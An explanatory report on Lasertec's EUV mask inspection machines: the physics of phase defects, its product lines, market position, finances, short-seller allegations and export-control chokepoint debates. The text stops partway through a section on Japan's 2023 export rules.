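# Lasertec: EUV mask inspection and the supply chain for AI chips

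## What do Lasertec's machines do, and why do EUV masks need them?

Lasertec Corporation, based in Yokohama, Japan, builds inspection machines for the semiconductor industry. Its best-known machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to check photomasks, the plates used to print the most advanced chips, including AI processors. Almost no other company sells such machines.

### Masks that are mirrors

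A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To make one layer, a chip factory, or fab, coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine, or scanner, then projects light onto the wafer using a photomask, or mask, which carries the pattern of that one layer. Developing the photoresist leaves the pattern on the wafer. The scanner repeats the exposure patch by patch until it has covered the wafer, and the fab reuses the mask on many wafers.

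Older advanced lithography shines deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), through a transparent mask. EUV lithography uses light of 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML sells scanners for it. The much shorter wavelength allows EUV to print finer patterns, according to Lasertec's product brochure *EUV mask-related inspection systems Lineup*. But almost everything absorbs this light, including glass and air, so an EUV scanner runs in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask has to be a mirror too.

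No single surface reflects much EUV light that strikes it nearly head-on. Mask makers therefore use a mirror made of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, stacked in pairs. The mask in *Investigation of 3D Patterns on EUV Masks by Means of Scatterometry* (2011) had 40 pairs, each half a wavelength thick, for a total of about 270 nm. Light reflected from one pair travels down and back through the pair above, so it lags the light reflected from that upper pair by exactly one wavelength. The 40 weak reflections are therefore in step and add up to a strong one. A plate with this coating and no circuit pattern is called a mask blank. A mask shop turns it into a mask by laying a light-absorbing film over the mirror and etching the circuit pattern into the film.

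A particle that lands on a wafer usually spoils one chip. A flaw on a mask does far more harm because the scanner copies it at every exposure. A fatal flaw ruins every chip on the wafer if the mask holds one chip pattern, or a quarter of them if the mask holds four copies and the flaw is in one. The losses continue until someone finds the cause. KLA, an American inspection company that competes with Lasertec, calls this a repeating defect. Big processors are the most exposed because large server chips can fill a mask's entire image field, leaving room for only one copy of the pattern (Meli, Bonam and colleagues, 2017).

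Many mask flaws never show up on the wafer. Those that do are called printable defects, and engineers commonly set the threshold at a 10 percent change in the width of a printed feature. A useful inspection has to find these defects and, ideally, not flag the rest.

### Phase defects

An amplitude defect is a flaw, such as a stain or particle on the surface, that makes part of the mirror darker. A phase defect shifts the timing of the reflected wave, with little effect on brightness. It typically starts with a tiny bump or pit in the glass under the mirror, or a particle caught between the mirror's layers, and the layers above follow its shape. Lasertec's glossary entry *Phase defect* describes it as a disruption in the regular spacing of the coating.

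The size of the shift is easy to work out. Take a bump of height *h* on the surface of the mirror. Light arriving nearly head-on has a distance *h* less to travel on its way in and *h* less on its way out, so its path is shorter by 2*h*. A path difference of one wavelength, λ, is a full cycle of 2π, which gives

phase shift = 2π × 2*h*/λ = 4π*h*/λ.

A bump 1 nm high, just a few atoms, shifts the phase of 13.5 nm EUV light by 0.93 radians, or about 53 degrees. The same bump shifts the phase of 193 nm DUV light by only 3.7 degrees.

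Published measurements use the same arithmetic. In *Actinic imaging of native and programmed defects on a full-field mask*, Mochi, Goldberg and colleagues (2010) equate a 90-degree phase shift at 13.4 nm with a pit 1.68 nm deep. In *Enhancing defect detection with Zernike phase contrast in EUV multilayer blank inspection*, Wang, Miyakawa and colleagues (2015) measured a shift of 19 degrees on a deliberately made defect and converted it to an effective height of 0.35 nm. An atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a fine tip, could not easily distinguish that defect from the surrounding roughness.

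The figures of 53 and 4 degrees are a fair comparison of the two wavelengths, but they don't reliably predict the damage on the wafer. Goldberg, Mochi and Liang's *Actinic Characterization of EUV Bump-Type Phase Defects* studied bumps 1.0 to 1.6 nm high and found that a simple model based only on the surface profile greatly over-predicted the measured change in image brightness. Layers smooth a buried bump as they build up, and light reflects from many depths at once.

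A timing error becomes a printing error because light from the bump interferes with light from the mirror around it. In perfect focus a pure phase defect can nearly vanish, but slightly out of focus it turns into a bright or dark spot, and a scanner never holds perfect focus everywhere. A defect near a circuit line prints more easily. In *Mask Defect Verification Using Actinic Inspection and Defect Mitigation Technology*, Huh, Kearney and colleagues simulated this effect for SEMATECH, an American chip-industry consortium. For dense lines 22 nm wide, a defect 40 to 50 nm across reached the 10 percent limit at a height of 0.7 nm. For 16 nm lines, the height was 0.6 nm. Away from any pattern, defects had to be considerably larger before they printed.

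### What DUV light sees and misses

Actinic inspection uses the same wavelength of light that will print the mask's pattern on the wafer, here 13.5 nm. The best independent evidence for it comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where researchers built EUV microscopes years before Lasertec sold one. Mochi and colleagues imaged the same mask flaws with an electron microscope, a DUV inspection tool and an EUV microscope, then compared the images with the printed wafer. One flaw, a shallow trench across a line, looked faint in the DUV and electron images, but the EUV image showed the line cut right through, as it was on the wafer. Another, a large stain, looked serious in the DUV and electron images but was mostly transparent to EUV light and printed only at one edge.

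DUV inspection can thus err in both directions. Mochi and colleagues acknowledge that non-EUV tools had originally found every defect in the study's sample, so it could not include any that only EUV light reveals. Such defects do exist, and *Wavelength-Specific Reflections*, a 2010 review by Goldberg and Mochi, credits an earlier Berkeley system with the first unambiguous detection of them.

The same review states that existing or emerging non-EUV techniques could identify most defects. DUV inspection remains good at finding particles and the larger errors in the absorber pattern. Todoroki and Miyai (2023) work for Lasertec but reach a similar conclusion in *Actinic patterned mask inspection for EUV lithography*, writing that DUV finds some printable defects but cannot find phase defects. When Lasertec's engineers compared two of the firm's machines, a phase defect 200 nm wide and 2 nm high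 was clearly visible in the EUV image and absent from the DUV one.

DUV inspection's other weakness is its resolution. *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (Min, Sung and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that included Lasertec staff, reports that an actinic machine resolved test patterns 4.7 times better than DUV. That is less than the fourteenfold ratio of the wavelengths, because resolution also depends on how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and DUV lenses gather a wider one than EUV mirrors. The paper adds that DUV tools had done most EUV mask inspection until then. Factories had been using EUV to print chips in volume since 2019, so the advantage of actinic inspection does not by itself prove that production would stop without it.

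### An actinic inspection, step by step

Lasertec's machine for inspecting patterned EUV masks is called ACTIS. The fullest public account of how it works is *Actinic patterned mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues, 2023). All four authors are Lasertec employees, so the performance figures are the manufacturer's own.

An inspection begins with the light source, which Lasertec calls URASHIMA. A container of liquid tin spins at high speed while infrared laser pulses strike the tin and turn a speck of it into plasma, which gives off EUV light. The spinning keeps fresh tin in the path of the laser and throws splashes back against the wall for reuse, so the source uses only about 4 grams of tin a day. The glowing spot measures roughly 90 by 45 micrometres.

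That spot is deliberately small because an inspection machine looks at one small patch at a time and needs the patch to be very bright, whereas a scanner has to light a large area. The light must also be steady, since a flicker can be mistaken for a flaw. Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues put the fluctuation at 0.2 percent, a tenth of the level in existing sources.

Curved mirrors focus the light on the patch. More mirrors collect the light the mask reflects and form a magnified image on a detector sensitive to EUV, while a stage moves the mask beneath them. All of this happens in a vacuum. Speed was a problem for a long time. Goldberg and Mochi describe an early Japanese prototype for blanks that took still pictures. Its camera would have needed 12 hours just to read out the data for one whole mask. A later version scanned the mask continuously.

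The machine then checks whether the mask's pattern matches the design. If the mask carries two or more copies of a chip pattern, the machine can compare them and flag the differences. This is called die-to-die inspection, a die being a single chip. If the mask has only one large chip, the machine computes from the design file what the mask should look like and compares the real image with that. This is called die-to-database inspection, and it takes much more computing but is also more sensitive. Real patterns have rough edges, which add differences to a die-to-die comparison from both patterns, but to a die-to-database comparison from only one, because the computed pattern is smooth.

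Designers have recently turned to curved mask shapes, which print better than straight-edged ones but require more computing because the software must approximate each curve with a polygon of many corners. Lasertec now draws the reference images on graphics processors and uses machine learning to make them look more like images of the actual mask.

After the machine flags a spot, engineers decide whether to repair it or leave it alone. Min and colleagues found this decision easier with actinic images, which were sharper and contained fewer false alarms.

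Fabs often mount a pellicle, a thin membrane, over an EUV mask to keep particles off its surface. Min and colleagues state that DUV tools cannot inspect through it. An ACTIS can, but its light crosses the membrane twice, going in and coming out, and the membrane absorbs some of it as heat. Too bright a beam would ruin the pellicle. The other reason for URASHIMA's small spot is that it lights little more than the area the detector images, which limits heating of the pellicle outside that area.

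### From blank to factory

A mask passes through three sets of hands, and Lasertec sells machines to all of them.

Making a mask starts with the blank maker, which uses two kinds of Lasertec machine. MAGICS machines inspect bare plates and coated blanks with conventional, non-EUV light, while ABICS machines inspect the coated blanks with EUV light. Lasertec launched the first ABICS machine, the E120, after five years of joint development with EIDEC, a Japanese research consortium (Lasertec, 2017).

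ABICS scans in dark field, meaning it blocks the main reflected beam and records only stray light. A flawless mirror then looks almost black, while a bump scatters light and shows up as a bright dot. Lasertec's engineers reported in 2019 that scanning one blank takes 45 minutes, and that a 2013 prototype could detect a bump 1 nm high and 33 nm wide. Goldberg and Mochi warn that a machine relying on dark field alone could miss a broad stain, which may absorb light without scattering any. ABICS also has a bright-field mode, but Lasertec describes it as a way to review defects rather than search for them.

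A blank with a few phase defects can still be used. Huh and colleagues describe how a mask shop can shift or rotate the circuit pattern before writing it, so that the absorber covers each defect and no light reaches it. The shop needs to know exactly where the defects are to do this, so ABICS returns to each one at high magnification to determine its coordinates.

After writing the pattern, the mask shop can inspect the mask with either an ACTIS machine or a MATRICS machine, which uses DUV light and handles both EUV masks and older types. Intel was an early user of actinic inspection. *EUV mask infrastructure and actinic pattern mask inspection* (Liang, Tezuka and colleagues, 2020) describes defects on masks for Intel's 7 nm and 5 nm generations that actinic inspection could detect but DUV and electron-beam tools could not.

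The fab checks the mask again when it arrives and periodically during use, since particles and contamination build up. Lasertec also makes a machine, BASIC, that inspects and cleans the back of the mask. A particle there does not print directly, but according to the review *EUV mask defectivity*, it can bend the mask when the scanner clamps it, which puts the image out of focus or out of alignment.

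Lasertec (2019) introduced the first ACTIS, the A150, as the world's first actinic inspection system for patterned EUV masks. Two further models have followed.

| Machine | Released | What it inspects | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABICS E120 | April 2017 | Blanks | EUV |
| MATRICS X8ULTRA | 2018 | Patterned masks, EUV and older types | DUV |
| ACTIS A150 | September 2019 | Patterned EUV masks | EUV |
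| ACTIS A300 | November 2023 | Patterned masks for High-NA and current EUV | EUV |
| ABICS E320 | December 2024 | Blanks for High-NA EUV | EUV |
| ACTIS A200HiT | October 2025 | Patterned EUV masks in fabs | EUV |
| MAGICS M9750/M9751 | Year to June 2026 | Blanks | Non-EUV |

The A200HiT is designed for routine inspections. According to Lasertec (2025), it inspects masks three times as fast as the A150 and is sensitive enough to find the defects that arise inside a fab. The company does not say how many hours each mask takes. Lasertec's *Business Report* (2026) presents the higher speed mainly as a way to lower the cost of each inspection. The same report introduces the M9750/M9751, which suggests that conventional light is still useful alongside EUV for inspecting blanks.

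Lasertec's engineers tested the A150's sensitivity on square holes 80 nm wide. The machine detected absorber errors of less than 20 nm, which in their simulations changed the printed hole by slightly under 10 percent. At least for this pattern, that makes the A150 just sensitive enough to meet the industry's limit.

### What High-NA changes

Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. A larger NA resolves finer detail. Current EUV scanners have an NA of 0.33, and the newer High-NA generation reaches 0.55. Liang, Miyai and colleagues expect High-NA scanners to print the patterns of the 2 nm generation and beyond in a single exposure (*Actinic mask inspection for the era of high-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet lithography*, 2024).

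A multilayer mirror reflects well only when light strikes it nearly head-on. At a numerical aperture of 0.55, the cone of light is wider, and some of the light would strike the mask at too great a slant. So the designers increased the shrinkage in one direction. Current scanners shrink the mask pattern by a factor of four in both directions. High-NA scanners shrink it by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so the pattern on the mask looks stretched.

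Features on these masks are large in the stretched direction, but inspection machines must also resolve the other direction, where features are smaller than anything a current scanner could print. Lasertec built the A300 for this purpose, with a higher NA of its own and different resolution in the two directions (Lasertec, 2023). Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues compared a prototype with the existing model, using test patterns that the manufacturer chose. Contrast rose by an average of 32 percent for lines 30 nm wide and by 36 percent for 64 nm holes. For deliberately made defects, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 30 percent higher, and the prototype detected sizes that the older machine had missed.

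Todoroki, Hanamoto and colleagues (2024) report in *Actinic patterned mask die-to-database inspection for High-NA EUV lithography* that the natural roughness of pattern edges interferes more with inspection at the higher resolution. They reduce this effect by using a reference image generated by machine learning.

High-NA also requires more masks. The pattern area on a mask is 104 by 132 millimetres (mm). Earlier EUV optics shrink it by a factor of four in each direction, so it covers 26 by 33 mm of the wafer. High-NA optics cover only half that area, 26 by 16.5 mm. A chip bigger than that no longer fits in one exposure, so it needs more than one mask for the same layer. Lasertec designed the A300 to run faster than the A150 because there are more masks to inspect.

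Blank makers face tighter limits too, because finer patterns are sensitive to smaller phase defects. Lasertec gave the ABICS E320 a new objective that magnifies 40 times for the dark-field scan and 1,500 times for review (Lasertec, 2024). During development, the company aimed to detect a bump 1 nm high and 30 nm wide and locate it to within 10 nm, so that the mask shop could hide the defect under an absorber line only a few tens of nanometres wide.

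## How did Lasertec win this market, and how complete is its hold?

Lasertec built mask inspection machines for about forty years before it sold one that used EUV light. The company began in July 1960 as Tokyo ITV Laboratory, a small business that designed and built medical X-ray television cameras. Two years later it incorporated as Nippon Jido Seigyo, or Japan Automatic Control. Its early products had little in common apart from careful measurement. One, from 1971, measured the tension of running magnetic tape.

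Lasertec next built machines to inspect photomasks. Its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2024), lists a machine from February 1975 that found pinholes in photomasks. In October 1976 the company followed it with a machine that automatically checked a mask's whole pattern for defects, which Lasertec describes as the world's first. The company took its present name in June 1986, a year after it developed a colour laser microscope.

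Over the next 15 years it built machines for several narrower jobs. A 1994 model measured phase-shift masks, which delay part of the light to sharpen the printed image. A 1996 model looked for particles on pellicles and on the backs of masks, and in 2000 Lasertec began inspecting mask blanks. Phase shifts, pellicles and blanks all became harder problems with EUV, and Lasertec already had engineers who had worked on each.

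### Why Lasertec built an EUV machine and KLA did not

EUV lithography ran many years late. Until chipmakers were sure they would use it, a company developing an EUV inspection machine risked spending money on a product no one would buy.

EIDEC shared that risk for blank inspection. Japanese chipmakers and their suppliers, including makers of masks and blanks, set up the consortium in 2011 to prepare the equipment and materials that EUV would need. It inherited work on actinic blank inspection from earlier Japanese research programmes and spent five years with Lasertec turning it into a machine factories could use. Its members were the kind of companies that would have to buy or rely on the machine, so Lasertec could learn what they needed before it had one to sell. The ABICS machine followed in 2017, and the ACTIS machine for patterned masks in 2019. Intel gave Lasertec one of its annual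 supplier awards in 2020.

KLA had the skills to compete. In the early 2010s it worked on an actinic machine for patterned masks, but shelved the project before bringing one to market. The economics were poor for a company of its size, because few factories use EUV and each needs only a handful of inspection machines. In 2020 one of Lasertec's EUV machines cost about ¥4.3bn, or $40 million, and Lasertec's total sales for the year to June 2020 equalled the price of about ten. KLA took in $4.14bn in the quarter to September 2026 (KLA, 2026), about 2.7 times Lasertec's sales for the whole of its last financial year, at 150 yen to the dollar.

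Lasertec deliberately looks for markets like this. Its stated strategy is to enter niches too small to attract large companies and too technically demanding for small ones, take a high share, and keep improving the product to maintain its margins. It sells or closes product lines where it has lost its advantage.

### A small company with outsourced factories

Osamu Okabayashi led Lasertec while it developed its first EUV machines. Tetsuya Sendoda had succeeded him as president by September 2024, and the company still works in much the same way.

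Lasertec outsources most of its manufacturing to partner companies and keeps its own staff for research, design and customer support, a strategy management calls "fab-light". This suits a business with widely varying demand because Lasertec does not have to keep large factories busy in a bad year. Between June 2020 and June 2024 annual sales grew fivefold, while the workforce grew from 448 to 1,017. Property, plant and equipment made up about a tenth of the company's assets in June 2024, and nearly half of that was land. Lasertec spent ¥12.2bn on research and development that year, 5.7 percent of sales, and opened a research centre in Yokohama, the Lasertec Innovation Park, in July 2023.

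Lasertec warns investors that some of the light sources and optical parts it buys have no easy substitute, so a supplier's failure could stop both research and production. The URASHIMA light source, launched in the year to June 2024, gives the company more control over one critical component, but Lasertec still depends on outside firms for others.

### Testing the "100 percent share"

Investors and journalists often credit Lasertec with 100 percent of the market. Lim (2024), in *This little-known Japanese company is a key player*, more cautiously describes a near-monopoly in inspection systems for EUV production. Lim also mistakenly describes the machines as checking finished chips rather than masks. The article quotes an industry researcher, Lucy Chen, who rates Lasertec's systems above those of its competitors. This implies that Lasertec has competitors, but whether it does depends on how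 broadly one defines the market.

The figure is fair for actinic inspection of mask blanks, because ABICS is the only commercial machine that searches a whole blank with EUV light. But blank makers also inspect with longer wavelengths, and Lasertec's MAGICS machines compete with KLA's for that work.

The figure is also fair for actinic inspection of patterned masks. No other company sells a machine that, like Lasertec's ACTIS, searches a complete patterned mask with EUV light.

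It is wrong for EUV mask inspection as a whole, because DUV tools long did most of that inspection, as Min and colleagues noted. KLA's Teron machines, which use 193 nm light, are the main alternative, and Lasertec also sells DUV machines for EUV masks. A mask shop that buys a Teron instead of an ACTIS loses some sensitivity, especially to phase defects.

In the overall market for mask inspection, Lasertec is one of several competitors, and KLA is the larger supplier. Most chips do not need EUV, so most masks do not require actinic inspection.

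Two other kinds of equipment do part of the same job. Electron-beam tools scan a mask with a fine beam of electrons and resolve smaller details than DUV light can. But they are slow, they cannot inspect through a pellicle, and their electrons do not reach far enough into the mirror to show most buried phase defects.

The German optics company Zeiss makes a review microscope, AIMS EUV, that uses 13.5 nm light, so Lasertec is not the only seller of actinic mask equipment. AIMS copies the scanner's lighting and optics to form the image that the scanner would project onto the wafer. Engineers use it to decide whether a known defect will print or whether a repair has worked. It is not built to search for defects. A microscope that viewed one 10-micrometre square at a time would need about 137 million images to cover a mask's whole pattern. AIMS therefore supplements an ACTIS or a Teron rather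 than replacing it.

Lasertec's monopoly is limited to inspecting mask blanks and patterned masks with EUV light, and buyers have partial substitutes for both. The company lists among its business risks the chance that a rival will bring out a better product first. A newcomer would have to match machines that have been in use for years and would need support staff near customers. Lasertec has had subsidiaries in South Korea since 2001 and in Taiwan since 2010.

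### Three customers

Lasertec depends on very few buyers. In both 2023 and 2024, the three customers its filings named as accounting for a large part of sales were Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

| Customer | Share of sales, year to June 2023 | Share of sales, year to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 33.9% | 31.9% |
| Intel | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Samsung | 11.7% | 23.0% |
| Together | 77.0% | 82.6% |

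HOYA and AGC, the two Japanese companies that make most EUV mask blanks, are the obvious buyers of ABICS. Neither appears in that list, and their purchases are probably much smaller than the chipmakers'.

More recent figures by country suggest that the mix has shifted. Lasertec's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Third Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) shows that nine-month sales to South Korea rose to ¥49.2bn from ¥29.1bn a year earlier, while sales to Taiwan fell to ¥31.4bn from ¥55.8bn. Sales to the United States barely changed, at ¥44.6bn. The country figures don't measure sales to Samsung or TSMC alone, since South Korea, for example, also has the memory maker SK Hynix.

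Because there are so few buyers, both they and Lasertec have bargaining power. Lasertec earns a gross margin of 59 percent and collects part of the price before delivery. In June 2024 it held ¥74.4bn in advance payments from customers. But if one of the three buyers cuts its spending, Lasertec has no comparable buyer to replace it.

### Sales, orders and services

| Year to June | Sales (¥bn) | Net profit (¥bn) |
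|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42.6 | 10.8 |
| 2024 | 213.5 | 59.1 |
| 2025 | 251.5 | 84.7 |
| 2026 | 230.5 | 77.5 |
| 2027 (forecast of August 2026) | 290.0 | 90.0 |

Orders have swung much more than sales. They reached ¥272.8bn in the year to June 2024, fell 61 percent to ¥105.2bn the next year and recovered to ¥237.5bn in 2026. Quartr's *Lasertec (6920) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, a digest from an investor-information service, attributes the fall mainly to weak orders for ACTIS. Lasertec also subtracts cancellations and changes from its order figures, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean few new orders. Lasertec's monopoly on actinic machines for patterned masks did not prevent the fall, because chipmakers could still delay their purchases.

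Sales fell less because Lasertec had a large backlog of unfinished orders. It stood at ¥462.2bn in June 2024, more than two years of sales at the time, and fell to ¥315.9bn a year later. According to Quartr's *Lasertec Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026), the backlog had risen slightly to ¥322.9bn by June 2026, with demand recovering especially for ACTIS and the DUV-based MATRICS. That is more than the ¥290bn of sales Lasertec expects in the year to June 2027.

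Lasertec's recent forecasts have been cautious. In its *Consolidated Financial Results for the Year Ended June 30, 2025* (2025), the company forecast sales of ¥200bn for the following year. It later raised this to ¥220bn, and actual sales were ¥230.5bn. Under a longer-term plan, it aims for annual sales of ¥400bn to ¥500bn by the year to June 2030, according to Quartr's *Lasertec (6920) Q1 2025 earnings summary*.

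Lasertec's results for July to September 2026, the first quarter of its financial year, fell short of expectations when it published them at the end of October. In Morningstar's *6920*, the analyst Jing Jie Yu attributed the shortfall to timing and raised the valuation of the shares because the outlook for orders had improved. Lasertec sells a small number of very expensive machines, and it warns that the whole year's results can change if customers take delivery of only a few of them late.

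Services, which include maintenance of machines already in use, are a steadier source of income. They brought in ¥58.6bn in the year to June 2026, a quarter of all sales, up from ¥29.0bn, or 14 percent, two years earlier. In Taiwan, services grew from ¥8.5bn to ¥13.0bn in the nine months to March 2026, even as sales of semiconductor equipment fell by more than 60 percent.

Most of the rest, ¥168.1bn in 2026, comes from semiconductor-related products. This category combines EUV and non-EUV machines, so the accounts do not show exactly how much Lasertec earns from its EUV monopoly. The non-EUV machines include DUV mask inspection, conventional blank inspection and tools for checking wafers of silicon carbide, a material for power chips used in electric cars. Demand for the silicon carbide tools has been weak. In 2025 Lasertec expected this weakness to reduce orders, according to Quartr's *Lasertec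 (6920) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

Lasertec still develops products for much older technology. In the year to June 2026 it introduced the MATRICS X712, which inspects masks used to make chips with features of 90 to 250 nm and larger. It uses a 266 nm laser and can inspect a mask in 22 minutes. Products outside semiconductors, such as laser microscopes, account for ¥3.7bn of sales, or 1.6 percent of the total.

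### The Scorpion Capital allegations

In June 2024 Scorpion Capital, an American short seller, published a long report accusing Lasertec of a colossal fraud. Short sellers bet on a falling share price, so Scorpion stood to gain if investors believed the report. Among other things, it alleged that Lasertec's next-generation EUV machine was a hoax and that the new research centre was practically deserted.

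Lasertec's management rejected the allegations of improper accounting when it presented its annual results, citing its earlier disclosures and an independent investigation, according to Quartr's *Lasertec (6920) Q4 2024 earnings summary* (2025). The investigation is not conclusive, since the company cites it in its own defence, and Lasertec's later accounts are a better test of the allegations.

Lasertec's accounts gave some grounds for suspicion. In June 2024 it carried ¥126.1bn of unfinished machines on its books, more than its cost of sales for the year. A dishonest company could hide losses this way by recording costs as inventory instead of expenses. Lasertec had also reported a net profit of ¥24.9bn in the year to June 2022, while its operations consumed ¥3.5bn of cash.

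The gap between profit and cash closed, whereas it should have persisted or widened if the profits were false. Operations generated ¥77.9bn of cash in the year to June 2025, close to the reported net profit of ¥84.7bn. The value of unfinished machines fell to ¥119.6bn by March 2026. Between July 2024 and March 2026, Lasertec paid shareholders ¥67.7bn in dividends and share purchases without taking on debt, and it still had ¥80.0bn in cash at the end. It also did not restate its 2024 sales and profit figures when it reported them again a year later.

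Customers' behaviour is also evidence against the charge of a hoax. Four years before Scorpion's report, Liang and colleagues described defects that actinic inspection had found on Intel's masks. After the report, chipmakers resumed ordering ACTIS machines and doubled their spending on Lasertec's services. High service spending could mean that the machines break down often, but customers who thought them worthless would be unlikely to have ordered more. The evidence is weaker for the A300, the machine for High-NA masks, because Lasertec does not publish sales by model and its own engineers ran the published comparison with the older machine. That leaves some doubt about how well the A300 performs in a factory, but it does not support the charge of a hoax.

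Lasertec's shares fell when Scorpion's report came out, but the price-to-earnings ratio in the company's filing implies that they still ended that month at about ¥36,090, up from roughly ¥21,550 a year earlier. Over the next 12 months they fell much further, to about ¥19,410. Orders were collapsing at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of that fall Scorpion caused. By 2 October 2026 the price had recovered to ¥46,130, according to Google Finance's *Lasertec Corp*.

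## Who calls Lasertec a chokepoint, and what do the export rules cover?

Policy researchers have called mask inspection a chokepoint since at least 2021, but they apply the word to a category of machines from several companies. The claim comes mainly from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) identifies which countries supply each tool and material used in chip production. It calls a tool a chokepoint for China if advanced chip production needs it, only companies in the United States and allied countries make it, and China has little or no capability of its own.

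### One row in a table

Khan and colleagues list Lasertec in a table under photomask inspection and repair, a market they put at $0.94bn in 2019. They name KLA, Lasertec, Zeiss and the American toolmaker Applied Materials as the four main suppliers. They rate China's capability as "none" and give its market share as 0 percent. They consider the category a chokepoint because companies in Japan, Germany and the United States make almost all of these tools and China makes none.

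The row covers DUV inspectors, review microscopes and repair tools as well as actinic machines, and it does not single out Lasertec. Lasertec had introduced the first ACTIS only that September. Its total sales in the year to June 2020 were about $400 million, so even if it had sold only mask tools, it would have had less than half of CSET's category. CSET's figure is also out of date, since Lasertec's semiconductor products alone now bring in about $1.1bn a year at 150 yen to the dollar.

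CSET is asking which countries control the supply, so a market with four suppliers can still be a chokepoint. A Taiwanese fab that dislikes Lasertec's prices can buy a DUV machine from KLA, but a Chinese fab can buy from neither company if the US and Japanese governments both refuse to allow the sale. Competition from KLA weakens Lasertec's bargaining position with its customers, but not the allies' joint position towards China, as long as they act together.

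### A lesser chokepoint

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) used this map to recommend export controls meant to keep China dependent on imported advanced chips. The United States and its allies could then withhold chips from military and other worrying users while still selling them for civilian purposes.

Khan lists photomask inspection and repair in an appendix of additional, less important chokepoints. An effective control would need at least the United States, Japan and Germany to take part, according to the appendix, and no such control was in force at the time. In the main text, Khan recommends controls on finished masks and on the electron-beam and laser machines that write them.

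Khan prefers to target lithography because each type of scanner is tied to particular generations of chips, so a control can be precise. A fab that cannot get the scanner also has no reason to buy the other tools for the same production line. This applies especially to EUV mask inspection, because a fab without an EUV scanner has no use for an EUV mask. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from shipping EUV scanners to China in 2019.

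The argument for controlling more than scanners is that China might build a working scanner sooner than expected. If only scanners were controlled, it could then import everything else and open new fabs. Wider controls would force it to replace many kinds of equipment at the same time. On this view, a control on EUV mask inspection matters mainly if the control on scanners fails.

Khan writes in an endnote that a chokepoint is more robust if the item is physical, expensive, and difficult to steal or copy, and if making it depends on know-how learned on the job. It is also more robust if the item has few suppliers, especially if economic forces such as high start-up costs keep newcomers out.

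Lasertec's EUV machines fit this description well, but these traits show only how hard a supplier is to replace, not whether chipmakers need its product. That need is a separate part of CSET's definition.

Chipmakers clearly need some kind of mask inspection, but not necessarily actinic inspection. CSET's claim of necessity covers mask inspection in general, and Lasertec has a monopoly on only a few of the machines used for it. The evidence for these two points therefore doesn't show that chipmakers need the machines only Lasertec makes.

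### CSET's later work

In July 2025 CSET published *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, a study of how Chinese toolmakers' market shares changed between 2019 and 2024. Their shares grew in six kinds of equipment, including etching, deposition and polishing tools. Process control, the group in which Khan and colleagues had placed mask inspection, is not among the six. The study does not discuss mask inspection or mention Lasertec. It identifies lithography as the critical chokepoint, with Dutch companies holding 79 percent of the market and Japanese companies 17 percent.

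The omission is weak evidence of China's ability or inability to inspect masks. CSET was looking for Chinese gains, and its data come from commercial sales, so they would not include a machine that a large company had built only for itself.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also runs an online map of the industry, the *Supply Chain Explorer*. The map uses its darkest shade for any tool or material where companies from a single country hold more than 75 percent of the market, and a lighter shade where three or fewer countries together reach that level. Mask inspection would get at least the lighter shade if the market still looked as Khan and colleagues described it. But the shading is by country, so it would be the same whether one Japanese company held the whole market or ten shared it. ETO added market shares for individual companies in July 2025.

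Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* introduces the Explorer's lesser-known chokepoints. For lithography, it highlights advanced masks, of which Japanese companies supply 53 percent and American ones 40 percent. It also covers machines that coat wafers with photoresist and tools that draw patterns without a mask, but leaves out mask inspection.

### Where the strong claim comes from

Compute governance is the study of how control over computing power could help govern AI. One argument in the field is that supplier concentration makes this control easier. Training the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of advanced chips. Because chips are physical objects, a government can count them and stop them at a border, which is much harder to do with software or ideas. Very few companies can make these chips, so a government has few companies to regulate, and a buyer who is refused has nowhere else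 to buy them.

The usual examples of chokepoints are ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. Khan's table of key firms lists all three, along with KLA and four other equipment makers, but not Lasertec.

The chokepoint argument only partly applies to Lasertec. A government that wanted to restrict actinic inspection would have only one company to regulate, in one country. But a buyer who was refused a machine might be able to use DUV tools instead, depending on how well they can do the job. A control on inspection machines would also be less selective than a control on chips. A government can block sales of AI chips to an army and still allow them to a hospital, but a fab uses the same mask inspection machine for phone processors and AI chips.

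The stronger claims that name Lasertec come mostly from investors and business journalists, who say it has a near-monopoly or the whole market. These claims are about market share and do not establish that advanced chip production would stop without the company.

Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* names Lasertec among ten companies affected by the export controls, citing a list from the Taiwanese news outlet DigiTimes. The list also includes Nikon, Screen Holdings and Tokyo Electron, and the restricted products include EUV mask testers. This makes Lasertec a company whose exports Japan controls, a narrower and better-documented claim than calling it a chokepoint.

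### Japan's controls of July 2023

The United States tightened its restrictions on chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and then asked Japan and the Netherlands to take similar steps, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Khan had warned that if the United States acted alone, customers would buy equivalent technology from suppliers elsewhere. In mask inspection, for example, a Chinese customer cut off from KLA could have turned to Lasertec.

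Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) released a draft of its export rules on 31 March 2023 (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). It issued the final version on 23 May, and the rules took effect on 23 July.

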